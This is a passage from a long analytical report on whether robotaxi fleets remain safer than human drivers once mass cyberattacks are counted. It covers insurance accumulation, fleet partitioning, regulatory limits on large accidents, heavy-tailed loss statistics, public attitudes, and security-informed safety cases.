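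An attack can also immobilise cars without touching their software. In March 2026, a cyberattack hit a US company that provides ignition interlocks, devices that stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Risk & Insurance reports that the insurer Munich Re and the testing company TÜV SÜD estimate the attack affected 15,000 to 30,000 vehicles, or 10% to 20% of the company's approximately 150,000 users. At $500 to $2,000 per vehicle, the loss of use cost between $7.5 million and $60 million.

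### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers face a similar problem, which they call accumulation, when a single event causes many policyholders to claim at once. An insurer can survive many independent crashes because the yearly total is fairly predictable. It may not survive thousands of insured cars crashing on the same afternoon, even if its premiums cover the long-run average cost of claims.

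*Cyber Risk for Vehicles* (2021), by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, predicts that cyberattacks will add some motor claims but that a fall in human error will largely offset them. This is close to the argument that automation is safer overall even after counting attacks. The report separately considers accumulation, where one cause produces many claims at once, and warns that the cost of a mass takeover could depend on how a contract defines an event. Hijacked vehicles that all collide in one accident count as one event, while crashes in different places count as several. An insurer whose own cover starts only above a certain loss per event could therefore recover nothing from hundreds of separate crashes. S&P Global (2026) says automation may make claims rarer but more severe and complex.

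Insurers have little experience for calculating how often such events occur. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, name only two cyber catastrophes of this kind, the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. They therefore use stress scenarios to test whether an insurer could survive a specified disaster, rather than to estimate how probable it is. In their scenario, a cloud provider, which rents computers to many other businesses, fails. They find that an insurer can protect itself by diversifying its customers.

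*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls for similar work on AI agents. Insurers have detailed models of hurricanes and earthquakes, and would need comparable models of many agents failing at once.

### Dividing a fleet to limit the damage

Engineers can change *f*, the reach of an attack, more directly than they can change attackers' intentions. Halving *f* doubles the break-even frequency. Vivek and colleagues calculate that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected vehicles, an attack on one network would have less than a 10% chance of splitting Manhattan's road network into disconnected parts.

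But dividing a fleet creates more targets. Suppose attackers take over a single network once every 50 years on average. If the company splits it into 20 equal networks, and each is as likely to be taken over as the original, attackers will take one over every two and a half years on average and reach a twentieth of the vehicles each time. Expected deaths stay the same if each compromised vehicle kills as many people as before.

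The division does lower expected deaths if attackers have limited time and must start again with each network. It also helps if harm grows faster than the number of compromised vehicles. That happened in Manhattan, where a small increase in disabled cars could turn local jams into the collapse of the whole road network, and it would happen if a very large attack overwhelmed the hospitals. But if all 20 networks run the same software, one flaw may compromise them all, just as attacks that beat the most resistant AI agent often worked on its competitors.

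*Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends separating systems within each car as well. Steering, braking and acceleration would have their own processors, memory and power supply, so that an intruder in the entertainment system could not reach them. The report also advises that a car should never depend solely on shared outside communications to avoid a crash. The car could still use warnings from other vehicles, but false warnings or a network failure should not be enough to make it hit someone.

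### The risk that ordinary cars already carry

A defender can reply that human-driven cars are vulnerable to mass attack too, so a fair comparison should count only the additional risk against automated cars. There is good evidence of this vulnerability in human-driven cars. *Computers on Wheels* (Blumenthal and Csernatoni, 2022) traces it to the computers that manufacturers began putting into conventional cars in the late twentieth century. The hacked Jeep had a human driver, and neither Consumer Watchdog's estimate nor the Manhattan model requires self-driving cars. Insurance Business's *Automotive ransomware more than doubled* reports at least one case in mid-2025 in which attackers took control of a vehicle's ignition and door locks through a phone app and demanded payment.

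Subtracting this existing risk can change the conclusion. Suppose that once in 20 years attackers compromise 10% of US vehicles, and that they kill one person per 100 compromised vehicles if these are ordinary connected cars, and three per 100 if they are automated. Attacks would then kill an average of 14,500 people a year with ordinary cars and 43,500 with automated ones. The 43,500 deaths exceed the 31,200 lives that automation saves each year, but automation adds only 29,000 of those deaths, so it would still save lives overall.

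The subtraction is only valid for cars that would otherwise have been connected. According to Consumer Watchdog, about a fifth of the cars in use in the United States were connected in 2019. The share is rising, and forecasts in Munich Re's *Managing cyber risk in connected vehicle ecosystems* are that about 43% of all vehicles worldwide will be connected by 2030. The reply therefore gets stronger as old, unconnected cars leave the road.

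Automation nevertheless adds risks. Blumenthal and Csernatoni point out that automated cars depend more on software and outside communication, and that attackers can deceive their machine-learning systems with altered signs. A driverless car has nobody inside who can pull the handbrake, though a driver offers little protection once an attacker has disabled the brakes. In most conventional cars, an attacker can interfere with a journey only after a person has begun it, but someone who controls a driverless fleet may be able to send many cars to a chosen destination at once.

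Regulators and drivers could also reduce the existing risk. Consumer Watchdog proposed a switch, costing about 50 cents, that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. An ordinary car can drive without a connection, but a robotaxi service needs one to send its cars to passengers. If regulators required such switches and drivers used them, ordinary cars would be harder to attack in large numbers, and the defender would have less existing risk to subtract.

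## Whether rare mass harm should count for more than its average

The break-even frequency gives a death in an attack the same weight as a death in an ordinary crash. Some regulators, and many members of the public, give large disasters more weight. For example, a steady transport system might kill 100 people every year, while a catastrophic one has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Both average 100 deaths a year, but people who give large disasters more weight would consider the catastrophic system worse.

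### Two systems with the same mean

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst stated share of outcomes, separates the two systems.

| Measure (deaths a year) | Steady system | Catastrophic system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of years | 100 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of years | 100 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of years | 100 | 10,000 |

In the catastrophic system, the disaster occurs in a fifth of the worst 5% of years, so the average over those years is 2,000 deaths. Banks often use a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the loss that only a stated share of years will exceed. At 5%, value at risk is 100 for the steady system and zero for the catastrophic one, because 99% of the catastrophic system's years have no deaths. An analyst who relied on value at risk would therefore call the catastrophic system safer.

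An F–N curve shows the same contrast as a graph. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis is the expected number of events a year that kill at least *N* people. The catastrophic system's curve is flat at 0.01 events a year from one death to 10,000, then drops to zero. If the steady system's victims all die in one accident each year, its curve is a hundred times higher, at one event a year, but drops to zero after 100 deaths. If they die in 100 separate crashes, the curve is a single point at *N* = 1 and 100 events a year. CVaR measured over whole years is the same in those last two cases, because both total 100 deaths a year.

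The invented robotaxi fleet from earlier sections causes fewer deaths on average than human drivers, 100 a year against 150. But in each of the worst 1% of years, it kills 5,050 people, 50 in ordinary crashes and 5,000 in an attack. That is about 34 times the human drivers' 150.

A critic can reject this fleet by giving only modest extra weight to deaths in an attack. If the critic multiplies each of those deaths by a weight *w*, the fleet scores 50 + 50*w*, which is more than 150 when *w* is greater than 2. A weight of 2 would also halve every break-even frequency calculated for the national fleet.

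### Official limits on large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industrial sites have faced this choice for decades. Britain's best-known benchmark is in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the criterion on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

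A single point does not show how the limit should change for larger accidents. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch university's online textbook, gives the usual formula for a limit line:

frequency of events killing at least *N* people ≤ *C* / *N*^*α*.

The constant *C* sets the height of the line and *α* sets its slope. If *α* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and engineers call the line risk neutral. If *α* is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and they call the line risk averse. In British practice, the line has had a slope of 1 and passed through HSE's point. The Dutch line has a slope of 2, and its values are given in Provincie Zuid-Holland's guide for local officials, *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024).

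| Deaths in one accident | Line through HSE's point, per year | Dutch line for fixed sites, per year | Dutch line for transport routes, per kilometre per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

How the two invented systems rank depends on the slope of the line. Suppose the steady system's 100 deaths a year all occur in one accident. Both systems then exceed the British line by a factor of 10,000, so they are equally bad on this test. If the Dutch line for fixed sites is extended to 10,000 deaths, the steady system exceeds it by a factor of 10 million and the catastrophic system by a factor of a billion.

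The size of these factors also shows that nobody should apply the lines directly to a transport system. HSE warned that its criteria applied directly only to major industrial installations. If the British line were extended down to single deaths, human drivers who kill 150 people a year in separate crashes would exceed it by a factor of 15,000. A robotaxi regulator could use the same slope but would have to choose a new height for the line.

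TU Delft describes a different Dutch proposal, which applies at the national level. The country's advisers on flood defences would add three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths a year. The steady system scores 100, since its yearly deaths never vary. The catastrophic system has a standard deviation of about 995 and scores about 3,085. The proposed limit for an activity as voluntary as driving is 100, which the steady system just meets. But Dutch road traffic kills about 650 people a year and would exceed the limit, so this limit too is hard to take literally for cars.

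### How firmly regulators hold to these limits

The Dutch line is a reference value and has never been a binding limit. A minister defined it in 1993 as something for officials to consider when deciding whether a development is acceptable. The province of Zuid-Holland says the line's ultimate purpose is to prevent social disruption.

Its role has shrunk since the Dutch Environment and Planning Act came into force on 1 January 2024. An evaluation found that F–N curves did not match how administrators and residents thought about risk, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety specialists. *Environment and Planning Act*, by the engineering firm Witteveen+Bos, calls the curves abstract and difficult to understand. Planners now start from "attention areas", the zones around a site where a fire,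 explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The province of Zuid-Holland still requires an F–N calculation if a project might push the risk above the reference value.

British practice has moved away from formulas that give large accidents extra weight. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, said that research had cast doubt on such explicit weighting. It told inspectors to prefer expected deaths as the measure, and added that HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE has since withdrawn this guidance.

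In Britain, the number of people an accident could kill at once can still affect which safety measures a company must adopt. A company must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A new industry guideline may settle some of the detail. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Neilson and Nicholls, describes a procedure that checks a site's F–N curve against HSE's criteria and later applies an "aversion" factor when weighing costs. Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* reported that the guideline was expected to be published later in 2026, after consultation.

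Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) also uses HSE's 50-death point in a consultation draft published in March 2026, *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026). The draft draws a line with a slope of 1 through that point. The HSA would always advise against a development if expected deaths outside the site exceeded 0.01 a year. Irish planners would therefore apply a strict limit to mass accidents without counting a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one.

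### Why a long record can give the wrong average

The mean, CVaR and the F–N curve all require an estimate of how often disasters happen, and 20 years of records can't give an accurate one for the catastrophic system. The records have an 82% chance of containing no disaster, which would make their average zero deaths a year. If they contain one, the average is 500 deaths a year, five times the true figure.

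Real hazards produce events of many sizes, and for some hazards the frequency of events falls slowly as their size rises. Statisticians call the losses from such hazards heavy-tailed. A common model is a power law, in which the frequency of events of at least size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. The exponent *a*, called the tail index, is the slope of the F–N curve.

Events can be grouped by the number of people they kill: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on. If *a* is more than 1, each larger group adds less to the mean than the one before it. If *a* is less than 1, each adds more, so the mean grows without limit unless something caps the size of the largest event.

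Several studies have measured these tails. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks that killed at least ten people, based on 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008. That exponent describes attacks of exactly a given size, so the tail index is one lower, at 1.4. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) reports an exponent of 1.93 for international attacks, which converts to a tail index of 0.93. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7 for financial losses from cyber incidents.

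| Type of loss | Tail index | How much rarer events ten times as large are | What each larger class adds to the mean, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks that kill at least 10 | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 times |
| Deaths in international terrorist attacks | 0.93 | 8.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Money lost in cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 | 4 to 5 times | 2 to 2.5 times |

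For terrorist attacks in general, deaths per attack have a finite mean, but rare events have a large effect on it. Under a power law fitted to these attacks, the deadliest 1% of those that kill at least ten people cause about 27% of the deaths. A short record will usually miss the worst attacks and give an average that is too low. For cyber losses, the recorded average tends to keep rising as more data arrive, as happens when the mean is infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found this pattern in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020, and warns that it could make cyber risk uninsurable.

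Real losses are finite because the world has a limited number of people and a limited amount of money. But with a tail index below 1, the estimated mean depends mostly on where the analyst places the cap, and the data do little to constrain that choice. The power law may also be wrong for the largest events. The 2012 study of terrorism compared the power law with curves that fall faster at extreme sizes but look similar over the range of attacks seen so far.

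None of these figures covers attacks on robotaxis. The cyber figures measure financial losses, and most of the terrorists used guns or explosives. Attacks with unconventional weapons had heavier tails than attacks with guns or explosives, which is a slight reason to expect the same of attacks with a hijacked fleet. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch questioned the common view that the worst attacks differ in kind from the rest. If they are right, many small attacks on a type of target are evidence that a very large one is possible.

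A slope of 1.4 is also shallower than the Dutch line's slope of 2, so a hazard that follows the terrorism pattern must cross that line at some size. If attacks killing at least ten people were a hundred times rarer than the Dutch value for fixed sites, attacks killing more than about 21,500 would still be too frequent.

### Limits when the attacker can choose

An F–N curve shows how often events kill N or more people. Brown and Cox consider these curves appropriate for earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, but unsuitable for attackers who reason. Attackers can change the frequency of attacks after reading the analysis or finding a new method. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible will also aim for the deadliest kinds of events, which have been the rarest in the past.

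CVaR has the same weakness. Even when the calculation is sound, the result depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If the yearly chance of an attack on the invented fleet were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the fleet's CVaR for the worst 1% of years would fall from 5,050 deaths to 550.

The largest number of people an attack could kill, shown at the right-hand end of the curve, depends less on guesses about attackers. TU Delft notes that a limit line can include a cut-off on consequences as well as on frequency. HSE likewise advised that, when there is uncertainty, a hazard's consequences may deserve more attention than its likelihood. The Dutch attention areas also give more weight to consequences, although the 2020 plan still left out accidents less likely than one in a billion a year.

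An operator can lower this maximum by dividing its fleet. Suppose the invented fleet is split into 20 networks with no shared flaws, each with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 250 people. The mean stays at 100 deaths a year, but the CVaR for the worst 1% of years falls from 5,050 to about 580, because killing as many people as before would require several separate attacks in one year. Anyone who gives extra weight to catastrophe has a strong reason to pay to divide the fleet.

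### Should a death in a disaster count for more?

The simplest argument for equal weight is that each victim loses a life, however many others die on the same day. If the invented fleet's risks fall evenly on a region of a million people, the fleet lowers each resident's yearly chance of being killed from 150 in a million to 100 in a million, so a resident who cared only about survival would choose it.

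Giving extra weight to disasters can also conflict with fairness. For example, one policy might be certain to kill one of two people, with everyone knowing which, while a fairer policy would give each of them an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies, but the fairer one has a 25% chance of killing both people. Someone who thinks two deaths at once are much more than twice as bad as one should prefer the policy that singles out one victim.

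Those who want to give mass attacks extra weight answer that these attacks do harm that the death toll doesn't include. A mass attack can overwhelm hospitals and stop a city's transport, and a town of 20,000 that loses 5,000 people may never recover. These are good reasons to estimate the harm more fully, but they don't by themselves show that a death is worse because others die at the same time. An analyst who adds the deaths caused by overcrowded hospitals to the forecast, and then multiplies the whole toll by a weight to allow for overcrowding, counts that harm twice.

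Lost trust can also lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths in the following year. If a city went back to human drivers for ten years after each attack on the invented fleet, the long-run average would rise from 100 deaths a year to about 105. It could never rise above 150 this way, because abandoning the fleet only restores the risk from human drivers. Lost trust therefore cannot make the fleet worse than human drivers on average, unless people also give up other safe technologies.

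People can also learn from steady harm. A company can study this year's crashes and prevent some of next year's, so the steady system's toll may fall below 100 deaths a year. There may be no warning before the catastrophic system kills 10,000 people. Even someone who counts all deaths equally has a strong reason to treat the two systems differently, because the chance to learn affects how many people will die in future.

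The argument from responsibility is about the cause of the deaths rather than their number. A company that connects thousands of cars to one control system creates a means of mass killing that did not exist before, and may owe the public more than a good average safety record. HSE gives an example of a low average failing to reassure people when someone seemed to be at fault. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, a risk that people often regard as broadly acceptable. The deaths still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had skipped cheap safety checks, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

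An operator is at fault if it could have limited the damage cheaply and chose not to. A defender of the fleet can fairly reply that the attacker bears most of the blame, and that a government that keeps human drivers on the road also knows people will die, but neither point excuses the operator.

HSE accepted that society may find some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Goodall points to radiation protection as a model. Its principles require a good reason for exposing anyone to radiation, keep the total harm low, and limit the dose to each person. A similar approach to robotaxis could require fewer expected deaths and separately cap the damage from one attack, without assigning a weight to each death.

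### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

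Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. That would meet the first standard, but it falls far short of the second. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and also found that people demand very high levels of safety. They attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this have little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

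Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter (2015) collected 5,000 responses from 109 countries for *Public Opinion on Automated Driving* and found that respondents worried most about hacking and misuse of the software. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults, about three-quarters thought that driverless cars would probably or definitely be easy to hack in ways that endanger safety.

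A successful attack might permanently deter many people from using self-driving cars. UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* describes research in Britain and Japan, led by the psychologist Phil Morgan of Cardiff University, in which most participants said they would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. UNSW gives no sample sizes or percentages, and the participants watched videos or used driving simulators. People who say this after an imagined attack may still ride again months after a real one, especially if robotaxis are cheap and convenient.

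Whether people object to the size of a disaster as such is less clear. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) surveyed people and found that they valued preventing deaths on the London Underground about 50% more than preventing deaths on the roads. The difference came from circumstances such as passengers' lack of control, and hardly at all from the possibility of a large accident. People may therefore fear a hacked fleet mainly because they would be helpless as passengers.

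### Betrayal by a safety device

People also react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) named this reaction "betrayal aversion". In one of their experiments, participants chose between two airbags. In a serious crash, a person with the first airbag had a 2% chance of dying. A person with the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself.

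Most people chose the first airbag, although the second was almost twice as safe, with a total risk of 1.01%. They made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced the 0.01% risk of betrayal with an equal risk from another cause, most people chose the safer device.

A hijacked robotaxi would be a betrayal of this kind, since one of the main arguments for the car is that it protects people. The experiments suggest that some of the public would reject a safer fleet for that reason, even if the risk of a hijacking were tiny and well known. Better information might not change their minds, because the participants had the correct figures when they chose.

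### From preferences to policy

These findings describe what people want, but a regulator still has to decide how much that should matter. HSE said in 2001 that decisions should reflect the values of society at large. It also warned that planning around unrealistic worst cases can alarm the public and lead to disproportionately costly safety measures.

A driver who picks the worse airbag mainly endangers the people in that car, but a regulator who bans a safer fleet because voters dislike the idea of hacking also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, who may not share that dislike. Betrayal aversion is therefore a better reason to let individuals refuse a ride than to forbid the service to everyone. Regulators still cannot ignore this aversion, even if they think it irrational, because robotaxis can't save lives if nobody will use them.

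The demand for a large safety margin is easier to defend, even for someone who counts every death equally, because the margin can offset deaths from attacks that the record does not show. A fleet five times as safe as the hypothetical region's human drivers would kill 30 people a year in ordinary crashes instead of 150. An attack that killed 5,000 would have to happen about once every 42 years to cancel that gain. If the fleet were only 10% safer than human drivers, one such attack about every 333 years would cancel the gain.

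## Safety cases that take attackers into account

A large safety margin can offset deaths from attacks only if the attacks stay below some size and frequency. An operator who relies on the margin should have to justify assuming those limits, and a safety case is the natural place to do it. Traditional safety cases help little with this, because engineers developed them to deal with broken parts, design mistakes and human error. Engineers call adding deliberate attacks to the analysis "security-informed safety".

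### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many engineers write safety cases in a format called claims, arguments and evidence, which draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s work on reasoning. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car crosses junctions safely when the traffic lights are dark". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, design documents or operating records. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) point out in *Security-Informed Safety* that an unjustified claim is an assumption.

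A claim like "the car is safe" is too broad to test. Engineers therefore divide it into narrower claims, and divide those again, until evidence can support each one directly.

For the claim about dark traffic lights, the evidence might be 1,000 test crossings without a collision, and the argument might be that lights usually fail at one junction at a time. The San Francisco power cut would have undermined that argument without changing the test results, because lights failed at many junctions at once. Attackers can cause the same kind of widespread failure on purpose.

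### Asking how malice affects each claim

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in an earlier paper also called *Security-Informed Safety*, described how to add attackers to a safety case that already exists. Their method has four steps:

1. Write out the existing case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Ask how malice could affect each claim, including the one at the top.
3. Look for security controls, such as restrictions on access, that could help to support the affected claims.
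4. Work out how those controls would change the design, then repeat the process.

Taking attackers into account changes engineers' judgement of how likely a hazard is to cause harm, but not the hazards themselves. For example, an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate, is dangerous if it delivers too much, whether the cause is a fault or an intruder.

Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump or a smart sensor. The top claim is that the installed device delivers its service acceptably. This claim depends on claims about the present and the future. The claim about the present depends on how staff have configured the device, how well they know it, and what the supplier delivered.

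| Original claim | What must change once attackers are included |
|---|---|
| The installed device delivers its service | State who might attack and with what resources. Add claims that the device does not leak information useful to attackers, and that nobody can use it to attack itself or other systems. |
| It will go on doing so | Cover malicious events as well as faults. Allow for attackers to improve and protections to weaken. |
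| Staff have configured it correctly | Restrict access to the configuration tools and add independent checks. |
| Staff know how to use it | Add training in security. |
| The supplier delivers devices equivalent to the one that assessors examined | Keep the claim, but scrutinise it much more closely. |
| The device has the right safety properties | Add security functions, and show that they do not make the device less reliable or available. |
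| The developer has dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities | Include attacks on the development process, such as a software tool that inserts malicious code or deliberately fails to report a flaw. |

In the third step, Bloomfield and colleagues match claims to a US government catalogue of security controls. For example, the claim about configuration could rest partly on giving each user only the access they need and dividing sensitive duties between people. A company can then use the same work to comply with a standard and to support its safety case. But showing that a control is in place does not show that it would stop a capable attacker, so the company still has to explain why it would.

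Alongside the case, engineers carry out a risk assessment. They describe the system and its possible attackers, then develop specific attack scenarios and concentrate on those with large consequences. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it will be "problematical" to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual British test for safety risks.

### Smart devices in nuclear plants

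A third paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, *Security-Informed Safety*, applies these ideas to smart devices in industrial plants, particularly nuclear ones. A smart device contains a microprocessor and does a specialised job. Its users can adjust its settings but cannot give it new functions. Examples include radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. Assessors of these devices often don't state their assumptions about attackers, so the paper gives a scale for stating them.

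| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| A | No access to the system, only scripts or programs that others wrote |
| B | Physical access but no special training. This includes people who do not know that their laptop is infected. |
| C | Basic security skills, standard tools, public information and some influence over ordinary staff |
| D | Expert skills, inside information, equipment to practise on and influence over knowledgeable staff |
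| E | All of this, plus new tools, large test facilities, the ability to coordinate several attacks, and influence over expert staff |

The same test results might justify confidence against level B but very little against level E. Bloomfield and colleagues expect government agencies to advise on which level to assume, because agencies have intelligence about real attackers. A design-basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a facility must withstand. The scale describes what attackers can do but not how often they will try.

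The supply chain matters because assessors usually examine a sample, and someone could alter the devices that the plant receives. A plant could buy anonymously, so that suppliers don't know where a device is going, or have assessors test the delivered devices themselves. A digital signature could show that nobody has changed the code on the way. The assessors' own evidence needs similar protection, because someone could falsify a test report instead of altering the device. A robotaxi company has the same problem on a larger scale, because it must show that every car runs the software it tested.

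Attackers can also make separate protective layers fail together. Suppose a plant has two alarms, each of which fails to sound in one emergency out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail in one emergency out of a million. An intruder who can reach both through the same maintenance laptop can silence them together, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to that attack. Thomas (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* that safety analysts cannot keep treating failures as independent or random if a cyberattack is a credible threat.

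Confidence in a security control also declines over time. Devices often use cryptographic functions to check that software is genuine, and researchers eventually find ways to break many of these functions. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone would find a way past a device's protection, the chance that it still held on an unchanged device would be about 35% after 10 years and 12% after 20. Nuclear equipment can stay in service for decades, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend designs that operators can refurbish, and security that does not depend on anything difficult to replace. Each update might introduce a safety fault, though, and the approval process may be too slow to keep up with attackers.

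Safety and security can conflict. A rule that locks people out of a device may keep an intruder away but also stop an operator from acting in an emergency. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that many systems in railways and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy to shut them down on purpose. Robotaxis have the same weakness, as the protesters in San Francisco showed by stopping them with traffic cones. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that operators need plans for recovering from a successful attack as well as for preventing one.

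### One joint argument or two linked ones

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada wrote an assurance case for over-the-air updates to car software, giving safety and security equal standing. It helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for protecting such updates. They later began to doubt that approach, because malicious acts can bypass a system's safety measures. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, 2023) proposes finishing the safety case first, then searching it level by level for anything a malicious act could undermine.

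They chose a takeaway coffee cup to demonstrate this because it contains no software. The original safety case concentrates on burns and assumes that the cup contains no toxic material. It claims that storage protects the cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, and that someone checks the storage every week. These measures would not stop someone from deliberately poisoning the cups. The revised case adds that the company restricts and monitors access to the storage area, vets the people who can enter it, and protects the packages from tampering.

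Bandur and colleagues rewrite these claims and the existing ones together. Listing them side by side would be simpler, but the separate safety and security sections would partly repeat each other, and engineers would be less likely to notice conflicts between them. In the rewritten case, the weekly check requires at least two people to look for both damage and tampering, then sign a record that nobody can alter.

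The cup example also shows why protection against accidents is not enough. A well-designed lid prevents a spill if someone knocks the cup over, but not if someone has secretly damaged the lid. To support a claim that engineers have found every hazard, Bandur and colleagues would add a second claim that independent experts looked for more and found none. That is useful evidence about accidents, but it is weaker against adaptive attackers, who may search for longer or use methods the experts did not try.

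In March 2025, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network for people who work on system safety, published *Security Informed Safety*, which gives guidance on joint safety and security arguments. It notes that some standards already require safety and security teams to interact, but that engineers have little guidance on how to structure a combined case. It uses the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, which Johnson proposed in a doctoral thesis. In this framework, the two disciplines work separately and exchange information at agreed "synchronisation points". Johnson partially evaluated the framework using case studies and found that it had some value for modelling how the two fields relate and for finding organisational gaps. The club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* describes further guidance, on evaluating risks that involve both fields, as still in progress.

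When safety and security teams work separately, specialists can use their own methods, and a company can keep details of its defences within a small group. But an important conflict can go unnoticed between two synchronisation points. For example, a robotaxi company's safety team might ask for a command that stops every car at once, so that staff can halt an attack. Its security team would recognise that an intruder could use the same command to block traffic across a city. If the safety case included a single claim about who can stop the fleet, and how, both teams would have to deal with the problem.

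### The fleet claim rewritten

The claim "this fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers" leaves most of these assumptions unstated. Suppose an operator plans to run 200,000 robotaxis in place of drivers who kill 150 people a year. Its safety case could replace that claim with five, each paired with a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the claim. The operator must answer each defeater or openly accept that the doubt remains.

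| Subject | Claim | Possible evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Without attacks, the fleet will kill at most 50 people a year | Crash record and tests | The record comes from older software and other cities |
| Attackers | Attackers will have no more than level D capability | Advice from a government agency | A hostile state recruits an engineer who built the update system |
| Reach | One compromise can affect at most 5% of the cars | Separate networks, and attempts by testers to cross between them | All the networks accept software signed with the same key |
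| Detection | The operator will detect an attack and stop the affected cars within 10 minutes | Unannounced drills | The attackers first block the stop command |
| Withdrawal | The operator will suspend the service if any of the other four claims becomes doubtful | Written conditions, with a named person in charge | That person is also responsible for revenue |

The claim about accidents has the best evidence, but it is a claim relative to a baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers often compare an AI system with people or machines that never received formal certification. A safety case based on a finding of "no worse than baseline" depends less on deduction from a design and more on statistical inference.

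The operator cannot prove that no level E attacker will ever target its cars, but it can show what would happen if one did. A regulator can then decide whether to accept the remaining doubt. The claim about how far an attack can spread is easier to test because it concerns the operator's own system. Testers can start with full control of one network and try to reach another. To limit the spread, the operator can give each network its own signing key.

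The claims about reach and detection are used to estimate how many people an attack would kill. Suppose that compromised cars kill one person per 10,000 cars every minute until someone stops them. After 10 minutes, they would have killed one person per 1,000 cars, the same ratio as in Consumer Watchdog's highest estimate. The fleet saves 100 lives a year in ordinary driving, so the break-even number of attacks per year is 100 divided by the number of deaths in each attack.

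| Which claims hold | Cars affected | Time to stop them | Deaths per attack | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 10 | 10 times a year |
| Reach only | 10,000 | 1 hour | 60 | 5 times in 3 years |
| Detection only | 200,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | once in 2 years |
| Neither | 200,000 | 1 hour | 1,200 | once in 12 years |

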